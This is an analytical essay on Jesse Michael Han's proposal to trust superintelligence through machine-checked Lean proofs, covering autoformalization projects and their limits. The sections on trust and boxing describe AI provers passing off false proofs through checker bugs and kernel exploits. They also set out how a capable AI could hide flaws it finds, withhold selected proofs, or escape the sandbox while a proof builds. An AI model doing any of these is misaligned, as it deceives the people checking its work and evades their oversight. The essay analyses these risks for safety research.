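# Jesse Michael Han's case for verified superintelligence through machine-checked proof

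## Who Jesse Michael Han is and how his case took shape

Jesse Michael Han is a mathematician and the chief executive of Math, Inc., a company that builds AI systems to write mathematics in a form a computer can check. Before that he worked at OpenAI and founded Morph Labs, which rents out cloud computers for AI agents to use. Since 2025 he has argued that machine-checked proof could make it possible to trust superintelligence, AI that reasons far better than any person. He calls the goal verified superintelligence, meaning a superhuman AI that expresses its outputs in a formal language so that a program can check them.

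Han's proposal combines two fields that developed mostly separately. Formal verification means proving, in a form a computer can check, that a theorem is true or that a program does what it should. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Much alignment work concerns how to train these systems or understand their internal workings, while Han's proposal focuses on their outputs.

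Han set out the case himself in talks. Two of the other main texts come from his companies, and an investor in Math, Inc. published a third, so it matters who is speaking in each.

### From set theory to OpenAI

Han earned his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh, according to the profile in AI Engineer's *Jesse Han*. His supervisor, Thomas Hales, had proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. The referees could not fully certify that proof, and Hales then led a project that took more than a decade to check it by computer.

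Han's own early result was of the same kind. With Floris van Doorn, he wrote a formal proof that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the usual axioms of mathematics. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had shown between them that the axioms can neither refute it nor prove it. Han and van Doorn wrote the argument in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that could check every step.

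The aim at OpenAI was to have a language model find the proofs. The company's GPT-f, from 2020, set the pattern. A model suggests the next step, a proof checker discards the steps that fail, and a search procedure continues from the rest. Training data was scarce because people had written few formal proofs, so Han co-developed a method called proof artifact co-training. Lean stores far more detail about each proof than its author typed, and the method turns that detail into extra training examples. In the team's Lean experiments, the share of test theorems that the model could prove rose from about 32% to 48%. Han also helped create miniF2F, a set of Olympiad-level problems stated in several proof languages so that researchers could compare their systems.

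All of Han's later proposals keep this division of labor, in which a model makes guesses that are often wrong and a highly reliable checker filters them.

### What a machine-checked proof is

Leonardo de Moura started the Lean project in 2013. Lean is a language for writing both programs and proofs. Here is a complete Lean theorem, with its proof, about the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which Lean calls `Nat`.

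```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  induction b with
  | zero => rw [Nat.add_zero, Nat.zero_add]
  | succ n ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, Nat.succ_add, ih]
```

The first line, up to the `:=` sign, states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The rest is the proof, by induction on b. The `zero` line handles b = 0, where a + 0 and 0 + a both simplify to a. The `succ` line assumes the result for some number n, labels that assumption `ih`, and derives the result for n + 1. Two rules about addition move the "plus one" to the outside on each side, which leaves (a + n) + 1 = (n + a) + 1, and this follows from `ih`.

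Lean expands these short commands into a full proof in its basic logical rules and passes the result to the kernel, a small core program. The kernel checks the proof rule by rule and accepts it only if it ends in exactly the statement on the first line. If a user deletes `ih` from the last line, Lean reports an error. If a user changes the plus signs in the statement to minus signs, no proof will pass, because the statement is then false. The kernel is the main piece of software that a user has to trust, but de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that users can also export proofs and check them independently.

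The kernel cannot check whether the first line states what the author meant. Someone who wanted a theorem about multiplication but typed a plus sign would get a valid proof of a different theorem. Lee (2026) writes in *(auto)formalization, but why* that the kernel's acceptance of a proof establishes "the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used". The same holds for programs, where the statement to be proved is a specification, a precise account of what the program must do.

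Rewriting a human proof in this form is called formalization, and doing it by hand is slow. The best-known case began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his theorems. He had spent much of 2019 on its proof and still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin finished checking it in Lean in July 2022, about nineteen months later, with only minor corrections. Such projects draw on Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, where authors can reuse any theorem already proved. Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems from more than 750 contributors (Lean, 2026).

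In autoformalization, an AI system does the rewriting. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, defines an autoformalizer as a system that translates mathematics from natural language into Lean and lets the kernel check the result. For the small theorem above, the input would be a textbook sentence such as "addition is commutative, by induction on b", and the system would have to produce all four lines, including the statement. The process has become much faster. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes formalizing a 145-page research paper of his own, with collaborators, in about 36 hours.

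### A coding assistant, then a superintelligence

Han mentioned none of this in his first public pitch for Morph Labs, *The Rise of the AI Software Engineer*, a short talk at the 2023 AI Engineer Summit. There he promised "the personal AI software engineer", an assistant that would know a programmer's code better than the programmer did. He presented the Morph Code Index, a searchable database of a user's code that could also supply a coding assistant with context and generate training data. He mentioned a query language that could "guarantee precise results" but did not explain the guarantee, as the summary in AI Engineer's *The Rise of the AI Software Engineer* notes. The reasons he gave for trusting the tool were that it was open source and that users would own their code, data and model.

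Morph also worked on formal proof. That same year, Han introduced Morph Prover, an open conversational assistant for Lean, and acknowledged that it made up lemmas and confused versions of Lean. The company also launched Moogle.ai, which Stanford's Brando Miranda calls the first search engine for verified Lean code.

By mid-2025 proof had become central to Han's case. Morph published an essay, "Verified Superintelligence", which the newsletter *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes at some length. The newsletter credits the company and names no author, so the essay is best read as Morph's position and not as Han's signed work. Morph began by criticizing how reasoning models are trained. They learn by reinforcement, which rewards right answers, so Morph held that they improve only on problems whose answers somebody already knows. A checker that could judge new answers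 would remove that limit. Morph presented safety as a further benefit, which it called "trustless alignment": if anyone can validate each output, nobody has to trust how the AI was built or trained. Better training and safer systems have been the case's two motives ever since.

Han made the argument himself in a nineteen-minute talk at the 2025 AI Engineer World's Fair, which AI Engineer's *The infrastructure for the singularity* transcribes in full. Most of the talk is about Infinibranch, Morph's technology for copying a running cloud computer in a fraction of a second, which lets an agent try several courses of action from the same starting point and backtrack from mistakes. Han reached alignment only after about fifteen minutes, and called it "fundamentally a problem of language". He said AI developers had struck a "Faustian bargain" with natural language, which made their models capable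 but left nobody with a firm way to check them. He argued that superintelligence needed a new, computational language that would let people attach algorithmic guarantees that an output is correct. He described verified superintelligence as a reasoning model that would think for a very long time, use formal verification software to examine and improve its own reasoning, and produce outputs in that common language.

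The demonstrations fell well short of this. In the main one, an agent played chess, handed parts of the problem to copies of itself, and used a restricted chess engine as what Han called the verifier. A chess engine's score estimates which side stands better but doesn't prove it. The audience saw a search guided by outside evaluation, which is part of the plan, but no formal proof.

Two announcements followed. One was that Christian Szegedy, a co-founder of xAI who had led the work on code reasoning for its Grok 3 model, would join Morph as chief scientist. Szegedy had worked for almost a decade on combining language models with formal methods. He had also co-invented batch normalization, a standard technique for training neural networks, and co-written early research on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a network misclassify them. He was still chief scientist on 2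 September 2025, when TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) presented his version of the case. It had the same two motives, with provably correct reasoning as both a path to safety and a source of data for training models that surpass human scientists.

The other announcement was the model itself, MAGI-1. Han said that early checkpoints had powered the demonstrations, that Morph would train it from the ground up to use Infinibranch, and that it was "coming in Q1 2026". There is no sign that Morph ever released it. AI Engineer's *Morph Labs*, a profile based on company sources as of 28 August 2026, describes a business in virtual machines for coding agents and does not mention MAGI-1. Morph may have dropped the model or continued the work under another name.

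The project did produce Trinity, an autoformalization system that Morph showed in June 2025. Trinity formalized an older theorem of de Bruijn about the abc conjecture, which concerns whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. Roughly, the conjecture is that c can seldom be much larger than the product of the distinct primes dividing a, b and c. De Bruijn's theorem shows that exceptions are rare. Among triples of numbers up to N, the number of exceptions grows no faster than N to the power 2/3, while the total number of triples grows like N squared. Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always* describes the formalization as "completely machine-generated", and also lists a "human-supplied blueprint", a plan of the proof.

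Lean users wanted to know how much the blueprint had contributed. Srinivas (2025), who opened the discussion in *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, suspected that people might have edited the blueprint repeatedly until the system succeeded. Kevin Buzzard, who had followed the announcement, understood that the mathematician Jared Lichtman had broken the proof into a chain of statements and noted which earlier ones each relied on, without giving the proofs. Eric Wieser, who had also followed it, reported that the team had added detail where the system got stuck, though apparently not often.

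The thread also records how people came to believe the result. People judged the statement and its definitions, which take up about a dozen lines of Lean, and software checked the rest of the 3,599-line file. Bhavik Mehta had written his own definitions with a colleague before any AI was involved, and he used Lean to confirm that Trinity's matched them. He then checked the finished code with a separate tool, and it passed.

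### A library, then public infrastructure

Han co-founded Math, Inc. in 2025, and the company announced its autoformalization agent, Gauss, that September. Morph supplied the cloud on which Gauss ran as thousands of agents at once, each with its own copy of Lean.

In Han's talk, the product was a self-checking model, and Morph's cloud was the only place to build it. In *A new dawn*, the new company Math, Inc.'s vision page, which has no byline, the plan is to build a library. The company estimates that Mathlib holds the equivalent of about fifty textbooks, and it wants a library a hundred times larger. AI agents would extend Mathlib through expansion, which adds new results, and compression, which reorganizes old ones under better definitions, much as Alexander Grothendieck's new concepts unified large parts of algebra and geometry in the 1960s. The company would train the agents to look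 for results that connect to many others, and each verified proof would serve as a reward signal for the next round of training. Superintelligence "aligned by default" would come at the end of this process, made possible by the library.

The most recent major statement is Electric Sheep's *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty*. A closing note names Tarun Chitra, Han and Lichtman as co-authors and says the piece first appeared on X. It is undated, but it cites results from February 2026 and a copy exists from 14 June, so it dates from the first half of that year. The publisher is Robot, an investment firm with a stake in Math, Inc., and much of the text explains why Robot is investing more. Its claims about rivals and results need reading with that stake in mind. One is clearly imprecise, since the list of Gauss's achievements begins with the de Bruijn theorem of June 2025, which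 Morph had published as Trinity's work.

This account now describes verification as a public good, infrastructure that would let anyone check a proof or a program without an institution's permission. It gives software as much weight as mathematics, though software was a side topic in the vision page.

The library has since drawn support and criticism from outside the company. Lichtman called for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, and Asher endorsed the call in September 2026. Three weeks later, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote that they sympathized with the goal but were "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible.

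### The argument in full

No single text contains the whole case. Assembled from all of them, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can reliably check reasoning that an AI expresses in natural language.
2. A small program can check an output in a formal language, whoever or whatever produced it.
3. AI can scale formalization up until it covers all of mathematics.
4. People can bring software, science and AI itself under the same check.

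Conclusion: people can trust a superintelligence that they hold to this check.

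## Checking the output in place of trusting the system

Han spent less than two minutes of his 2025 talk on alignment, and his diagnosis was broader than the plan he based on it. In the transcript from AI Engineer, he traces "all problems around alignment" to "the insufficiencies of our language" and credits the idea to Wittgenstein. He meant the Faustian bargain with natural language, and he proposed a computational language with "algorithmic guarantees of the correctness of outputs".

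The claim about "all problems" is hard to defend, because a formal language lets people check an AI's output but doesn't affect what the AI is trying to achieve. A system could write flawless Lean while pursuing goals its developers never intended. Han did not argue for this stronger claim in the talk, and his plan doesn't depend on it.

Morph's essay "Verified Superintelligence," whose slogan was "The proof is in the output," proposes a narrower idea called trustless alignment. It concerns only whether people can validate each output, not where misalignment comes from.

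Szegedy's version of the argument also considers deliberate attacks. TWIML AI's description of its September 2025 interview contrasts provably correct reasoning with the informal reasoning of current language models, which is prone to "errors and subversion". The description doesn't connect this to Szegedy's early work on adversarial examples, but tricks of that kind wouldn't work on a proof checker, because it is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules.

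### Why the prover's motives drop out

Finding the prime factors of 8,051 may take a while, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying. The product doesn't depend on the skill or honesty of whoever supplied the numbers.

A formal proof has this property on a much larger scale. A prover has to find a path through an enormous number of possible steps, while the kernel only has to apply its rules to the steps it is given. Checking takes no insight, so the kernel can reach a definite verdict on a proof far too long for any person to follow. That verdict doesn't depend on anything about the prover, because the kernel rejects a proof at the first step that breaks a rule, whether the error is an honest mistake or a deliberate trick.

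People still have to read the statement, but statements are usually short. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives Fermat's Last Theorem as the example. Its proof runs to hundreds of pages, while the theorem fits on two lines of Lean:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : Nat) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The first line introduces four natural numbers and requires a, b and c to be greater than zero. The second states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A person who can read those lines knows what a proof would establish without understanding any of the proof. Trinity's abc result also had a short statement relative to its proof.

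Han's first premise, that nobody can reliably check reasoning in natural language, is too strong if taken literally. Mathematicians check each other's prose all the time, and Scholze's theorem needed only minor corrections when Commelin's team put it into Lean. Miranda's essay suggests a version that is much easier to accept. It reports colleagues' worry that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim, and some come away confident in results they can't explain. After OpenAI reported in May 2026 that a model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, Miranda added that informal expert review "will not scale by itself".

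### What a user still has to trust

Lean's developers don't consider a successful build sufficient when the prover might be hostile. In the Lean reference manual, they distinguish honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. They recommend stricter checks the less the user trusts the prover.

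| Check | What it establishes | What the user still trusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful build | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | Every earlier result it relies on, and all imported code |
| List of axioms | No gaps or added assumptions anywhere in the chain | The honesty of whoever wrote the imported code |
| lean4checker | The stored proofs pass when the kernel runs them again | That no cunning code has altered the statement's meaning or taken over the computer |
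| Comparator | The proof matches a statement that the user wrote separately | Lean's logic and kernel, the sandbox, Comparator itself, and the user's own statement |

The gaps in the first row are easy to exploit. A Lean author can write `sorry` in place of a proof, and later theorems can rely on the unproved result while their own checks show no problem. An author can also declare the desired conclusion as an axiom, or change the definition of a term. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The proof is trivial if an earlier line defines "prime" as any number above zero.

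AI provers have already produced "proofs" that exploited a flaw in the checking. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), Lean's `apply?` command could, before version 4.20.0, report success when no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The case also counts against Han's diagnosis, because the model produced these proofs while working in a fully computational language against an automatic checker.

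Lean's *Comparator* closes most of these gaps. The user writes the theorem in a challenge file and the prover supplies a solution file. Comparator builds both in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach, and exports the results. It then checks that the theorem and every definition it uses are the same in both files, that the proof relies only on axioms the user has permitted, and that the kernel accepts the proof. The user can also switch on nanoda, a second kernel. The Lean FRO, the nonprofit behind Lean, built the tool for a series of AI mathematics competitions.

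Math, Inc. requires Comparator for its own benchmark, *FormalQualBench*, a set of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam. Each problem is a small Lean file containing the necessary definitions, one theorem statement and a placeholder for the proof. The contestant leaves this file as the challenge and writes the proof in another. Proofs may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the sample settings leave the second kernel off. Because Math, Inc. wrote the formal statements, the benchmark tests whether a system can prove a theorem but not whether it can translate a theorem into Lean. The company expected systems to approach saturation "within a few months", but the benchmark's description gives no scores. Lean runs a separate public leaderboard of hard formalization problems, which Axiom Math's prover led in early September 2026 with 264 solved.

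The kernel itself failed twice in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious program running alongside the kernel could make it accept any theorem, but Comparator was not affected. The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. The disproof contained no `sorry` and exploited an error in how the kernel handled certain data types. According to the developers' account, quoted by Tildes forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "False" on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

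This bug did get past Comparator. The second kernel didn't share it, but according to Lean's notes on the fix (2026), Kumar had demonstrated that a single proof could exploit both this flaw and an unrelated one in the second kernel. So Han's second premise, that a small program can check an output "whoever or whatever produced it", needs a qualification. The prover's honesty doesn't matter if the checker is correct, but a more capable prover is better at finding the checker's flaws. People disclosed both flaws in July and the developers fixed them, but a superintelligence that wanted a false theorem accepted would have no reason to disclose the flaws it found. However, the kernel is small and public, defenders can also use AI to search it, and an attacker has to defeat every independent kernel that a careful user runs.

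### A valid proof of the wrong statement

No kernel can help with a badly chosen statement. Suppose a bank wants to be sure that no withdrawal can take an account below zero, and someone writes this:

```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
    0 ≤ balance - withdrawal :=
  Nat.zero_le (balance - withdrawal)
```

Lean accepts a proof that a bank balance never falls below zero after a withdrawal if the theorem uses the type `Nat` for the amounts. `Nat` has no negative numbers, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and a customer who has $2 and withdraws $3 satisfies the theorem. The theorem would still hold if the bank allowed unlimited overdrafts. The proof is sound, and Comparator would pass it. If the author replaces `Nat` with `Int`, which includes negative whole numbers, the statement becomes false and no proof can pass.

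Mistakes like this occur in published mathematics benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem about the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean version required that no smaller number be a period, but zero counts as a period of every sequence, so nothing could meet the condition. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could finish in a line or two. They also report that Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved Erdős Problem 124. The formal statement was weaker than the one Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

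Their automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across 13 released versions of five benchmarks. In 398 cases, the tools proved that something was wrong, for example by producing a counterexample. More than half of those cases came from a single benchmark, and the versions overlap, so the totals can't serve as an error rate. The tools also can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended problem. The researchers tested language models on that task, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. Stronger models have appeared since then, but a user who relies on an AI for this comparison is again trusting an AI's judgment.

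The instructions for Comparator give a neater example. A user who doesn't know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might ask for a statement equivalent to it, expecting the answer "true" or "false". A prover could instead answer with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so Lean's developers require another check, possibly by a person, whenever the prover fills in part of the question.

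Miranda calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all", because people will rely on it. Someone therefore still has to review the statement and understand it. This is practical for most theorems, since a statement of a few lines is far easier to review than a proof of hundreds of pages.

### Boxing and alignment

The main objection to trustless alignment is that it isn't alignment, even if the checker works and the statements are right. The newsletter that quoted Morph's essay called the approach "a boxing strategy", meaning that people "police the boundary between the AI and the world". They wouldn't need to do that with an aligned system. The writer was only half serious, and wondered whether anyone outside the AI safety community would care about the difference.

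The objection is accurate as a description. Comparator's guarantee depends on a box, since its instructions assume that the prover's code can't escape the sandbox, and the recommended command works around a known hole in it. How much the objection matters depends on what people need from alignment. The essay *what is it to solve the alignment problem* defines a solution that does not require an AI to share human values, but it distinguishes solving the problem from handling it in a way that gives up the main benefits of superintelligence. A box that lets only theorems out may give up those benefits, and so handle the problem without solving it.

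Han didn't address the objection in the talk. The best reply, reconstructed here from other people's work, is that an output can be safe to use whatever the system's goals. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue this in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They write that a system "cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", however intelligent it becomes, and that people can require even an inscrutable AI to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Cheap, reliable hardware can check those proofs whether or not the AI is aligned. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, by Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), proposes a similar arrangement called proof-carrying output, in which an AI returns each answer with a machine-checkable proof.

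The reply works well in a restricted case. A mathematician writes a theorem in Lean, an AI with unknown motives sends back a proof, Comparator accepts it, and the mathematician uses the theorem without reading the proof. Unless the AI can get past the checking software or the sandbox, the worst it can do is send back nothing.

A system that chooses which questions to answer can influence its users by withholding proofs. If it answers 60 questions out of 100, all 60 proofs may be valid, while the missing 40 include every theorem that would have exposed a weakness the system hopes to use. Users can't tell whether it refused to answer or failed to find a proof. They could demand a proof or a disproof each time, but some statements have neither under the usual axioms, including the continuum hypothesis, which Han has worked on. Han could also suggest putting the same questions to several unrelated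 systems, so that users would notice when only one failed to answer. This reply is also a reconstruction, and it fails if the systems share a motive. People keep more control when they set the questions themselves, but the library plan from Math, Inc. would have agents look for promising results on their own.

An AI that acts without submitting a proof avoids the check entirely. This matters particularly for Han's proposal because the model in the talk would use outside software at high speed while still reasoning. Infinibranch can return a virtual machine to an earlier state, but as AI Engineer points out, it can't recall a request already sent to an external service. Submitting a proof can also give an AI an opportunity to act, because Lean runs code from a file while building it. According to the Lean manual, a determined attacker could compromise the user's computer, "after which no further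 meaningful checks are possible". Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof before every action, but this works only if something physically prevents actions without one and somebody defines "safe" in formal terms.

True results can also be harmful. A proof that some fast method breaks a widely used cipher would pass every test in the table above, and it would make the method more valuable to a thief, who could be sure it worked. Mark Pesce's *Limits and Methods* argues more generally that a proof checker works equally well on the output of a mind of any size, but people's ability to judge whether a verified result "was worth wanting" does not keep up. Han's best answer, again a reconstruction, is that people shouldn't request dangerous results. That means trusting whoever makes the request instead of the AI, and trustless alignment doesn't limit what they may ask.

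David Dalrymple, known as davidad, is a prominent supporter of formal guarantees who worked on the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency. His emphasis has changed for a related reason. According to the episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he still considers proof infrastructure essential but no longer thinks global coordination on the safe use of AI is plausible. He now sees the crucial question as whether aligned AI systems can recognize shared notions of good and band together to defend them. A proof checker protects people only from systems whose operators agree to use it, so the aims of a superintelligence released without one matter a great deal.

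## Whether AI can translate mathematics into checkable form at scale

A proof checker can't check a theorem that exists only in prose, as most mathematics does. Han's third premise is that AI can translate all of it into checkable form. On its vision page, Math, Inc. relies not only on running more agents but also on a "virtuous cycle", in which each result that an agent formalizes makes the next one easier.

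### The library and the reward

The cycle runs in four steps.

1. An agent takes a known result and writes its statement and proof in Lean.
2. The kernel accepts or rejects the proof. This verdict needs no human grader, so developers can use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent improves.
3. The accepted result joins the library.
4. Later agents cite the result instead of proving it again, which brings harder theorems within reach.

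A cycle that rewarded nothing but accepted proofs would soon go wrong. Take these three small theorems:

```
theorem three_add_zero : 3 + 0 = 3 := rfl
theorem seven_add_zero : 7 + 0 = 7 := rfl
theorem any_add_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl
```

In Lean, `rfl` proves an equation whose two sides are equal by definition. The kernel accepts all three theorems, although the last one makes the others unnecessary. An agent that earned a point for every accepted proof could go on to 8 + 0 = 8 and continue indefinitely. Math, Inc. therefore pairs expansion with compression, which here would keep only the third theorem. Its example of a well-connected result is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems by assuming it is true, so a proof would establish them all. The company doesn't explain how it would turn compression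 or connectedness into a score that an agent can learn from.

It is also unclear whether Math, Inc. has run the cycle. When the company announced Gauss, Poiroux (2025) invited questions from Lean users on its behalf in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. Jason Rute asked whether the company was training a model or only running existing ones inside an agent system. Poiroux answered many other questions in the thread but did not answer Rute's.

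### What people supplied

Math, Inc. measures its progress in lines of Lean. Its *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* lists about 3,500 lines for de Bruijn's theorem in June 2025, 25,000 for the strong prime number theorem that September, and 200,000 for sphere packing in February 2026. Each figure is seven or eight times the one before. How much preparatory work people had to do matters just as much for Han's premise.

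People did a great deal of preparation before Trinity, Gauss's predecessor at Morph, formalized de Bruijn's theorem. The blueprint divided a short classical proof into 67 lemmas, and people spot-checked the results.

The prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, and the strong version puts a tighter limit on the error. Gauss and its supervisors formalized the strong version in about three weeks. Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao's Lean project on the prime number theorem had taken about 18 months, but Rute pointed out that many of its participants were still learning Lean. Gauss also built on that project, adapting some of its files for the last part of the proof. People wrote the blueprint, although a language model drafted some of the informal proofs. When Gauss failed at a step, it returned an analysis of the failure, and a mathematician added intermediate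 statements until the steps were small enough. People also checked the critical Lean statements by hand. Poiroux reported that Gauss could manage larger steps as the work approached the main theorem, as the cycle predicts, but didn't say what caused this.

The sphere packing problem is to find how densely equal spheres can fill a space. In eight dimensions the best arrangement, called E8, fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Maryna Viazovska proved this in 2016 using a 2003 result by Cohn and Elkies. They had shown that any function f that meets certain conditions gives an upper bound on the density of every packing. The bound is f(0)/f̂(0) times the volume of a ball of radius 1/2, where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f. Viazovska found a "magic" function for which the bound is exactly π⁴/384, so no packing can be denser than E8.

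Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that before Gauss took over, the project's team had written a detailed blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean, including the definitions and the statement of the main theorem. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska had started the project in March 2024. One large gap was the proof that the Fourier transform leaves one of the magic function's two parts unchanged and reverses the sign of the other. Proving this in Lean meant shifting a path of integration that runs right to the edge of the region where the functions are defined. Gauss filled this gap and all the others in five days, while the team had expected to need another six months. This brought the code to 80,000 lines, which a later pass cut to 60,000.

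The 24-dimensional case took two weeks and involved much less help. "We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Poiroux says in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. Gauss looked up other literature by itself and turned the paper into about 120,000 lines. It did have earlier work to start from, because the 24-dimensional proof builds on the 8-dimensional one.

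Hack VC, an investor in the company, writes in *Why we invested in Math Inc* that Gauss formalized both dimensions in three weeks "with no humans in the loop". But Math, Inc. itself says Gauss proved the "remaining results" in eight dimensions after people had written the blueprint and an extensive codebase. The investor's phrase is close to accurate only for dimension 24.

### The sphere-packing dispute

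Hariharan's team accepted AI-written contributions, revised them to its own standard and merged them. Math, Inc. contributed in November 2025 and then stopped communicating. A few months later, the team learned that the company had finished the proof. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) recalls Hariharan arriving at the office door "looking pale", and quotes Matt Ballard, who called the episode a "drive-by proving". The team worried that the company would present two years of work, mostly by early-career researchers, as a success for AI alone. It worried more that the company would declare the project finished. The project's purpose was to understand the proof of Viazovska's theorem better, though nobody had doubted the result, and to build a library for later work. Few people would volunteer to tidy a project that others considered finished.

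"We put a lot of work into it over two years," Hariharan told Scientific American, adding that part of the formalization was meant for a student's thesis. Poiroux replied that Math, Inc. was a very small team that had set the project aside to improve Gauss. The company then tried the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when the test produced the whole proof. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," Poiroux said, and promised to be more careful in future. This explains the silence in the autumn, but not why the company didn't tell the team before it began the test.

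Math, Inc. shared the credit in its announcement and promised to help bring the code up to the project's standard. In March, Avigad described the community as "cautiously optimistic". Poiroux joined Hariharan's team as a co-author of the April paper, when the cleanup was under way. By October the team had given up on cleaning the eight-dimensional code. Avigad and colleagues report that repairing it was more trouble than it was worth, so the team threw it away and wrote its own version, "still with ample help from AI".

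### Proofs that nobody wants to maintain

The faults in the discarded code resemble the three little theorems above. Hariharan and colleagues found separate proofs of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2, special cases of results already in Mathlib, and single proofs that ran for hundreds of lines. Gauss repeated patterns where a person would have extracted a reusable lemma. The researchers concluded that generating the proof had been easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000.

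Lean users had seen the same faults in the formalization of the prime number theorem. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for `structure` and `class`, the keywords Lean authors use to bundle related ideas into a new concept, and found neither. David Renshaw ran an automatic search and found duplicates. Kim Morrison noted that old proofs break because Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and that an autoformalizer that can't repair them can't contribute to a shared library.

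Math, Inc. largely agrees with the critics. It calls organizing and maintaining formal knowledge "harder and more consequential" than producing proofs that compile. As a first step, it cites Gauss's reduction of its own sphere-packing code from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But shorter code doesn't necessarily contain better concepts, and the team still discarded the eight-dimensional part.

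How much this weakens Han's case depends on what he needs the library for. Someone who only wants to cite a theorem needs its statement, and can ignore an ugly proof as long as the kernel accepts it. That is enough for Han's safety argument, but the cycle also needs good definitions and intermediate lemmas, because later agents have to build on them. Avigad and colleagues fear that a bad formalization of all mathematics would be worse than wasteful, because it would remove the incentive to make a good one.

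Upkeep may be the easiest of these problems to automate. *TauCeti* is a Lean library that AI agents write, review and maintain, following roadmaps that people control. Every hour, a program picks up the latest usable version of Mathlib, and agents repair whatever the new version breaks before the update goes in.

### Larger projects at other companies

Gauss is not the only AI system that can formalize mathematics at scale. In September 2026, Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents followed a published simplification of Andrew Wiles's proof. People gave mathematical help only through occasional instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

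The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that records which theorems depend on which, keeps statements separate from proofs, and gives each statement a plain-language description so that other agents can find it. This is good evidence for the last step of the cycle, because agents using the same kind of model got much further once they could find and reuse each other's results.

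Axiom, a competitor of Math, Inc., went further in October. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, show the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. Bhavik Mehta, of the sphere-packing team, was one of the four core contributors.

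The work found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, one of which required the proof to take a different route. Avigad and colleagues had argued that formalizing a theorem nobody doubts is worthwhile only for what it adds beyond correctness. The errata suggest that checking the proof of such a theorem still has some value, because a true theorem can rest on a faulty published argument.

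Axiom next built a library whose definitions others can import. *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes how agents translated the Stacks Project, the roughly 7,500-page standard reference on algebraic geometry, into 16 million lines of Lean. Earlier in the year, Poiroux had said that Gauss could not attempt many areas because Lean lacked the building blocks, and the library supplies them for one large area. The agents greatly expanded Lean's coverage, but people had already done most of the compression. The Stacks Project was unusually well organized to begin with, because hundreds of mathematicians had spent two decades giving each result a permanent label and noting what it depends on.

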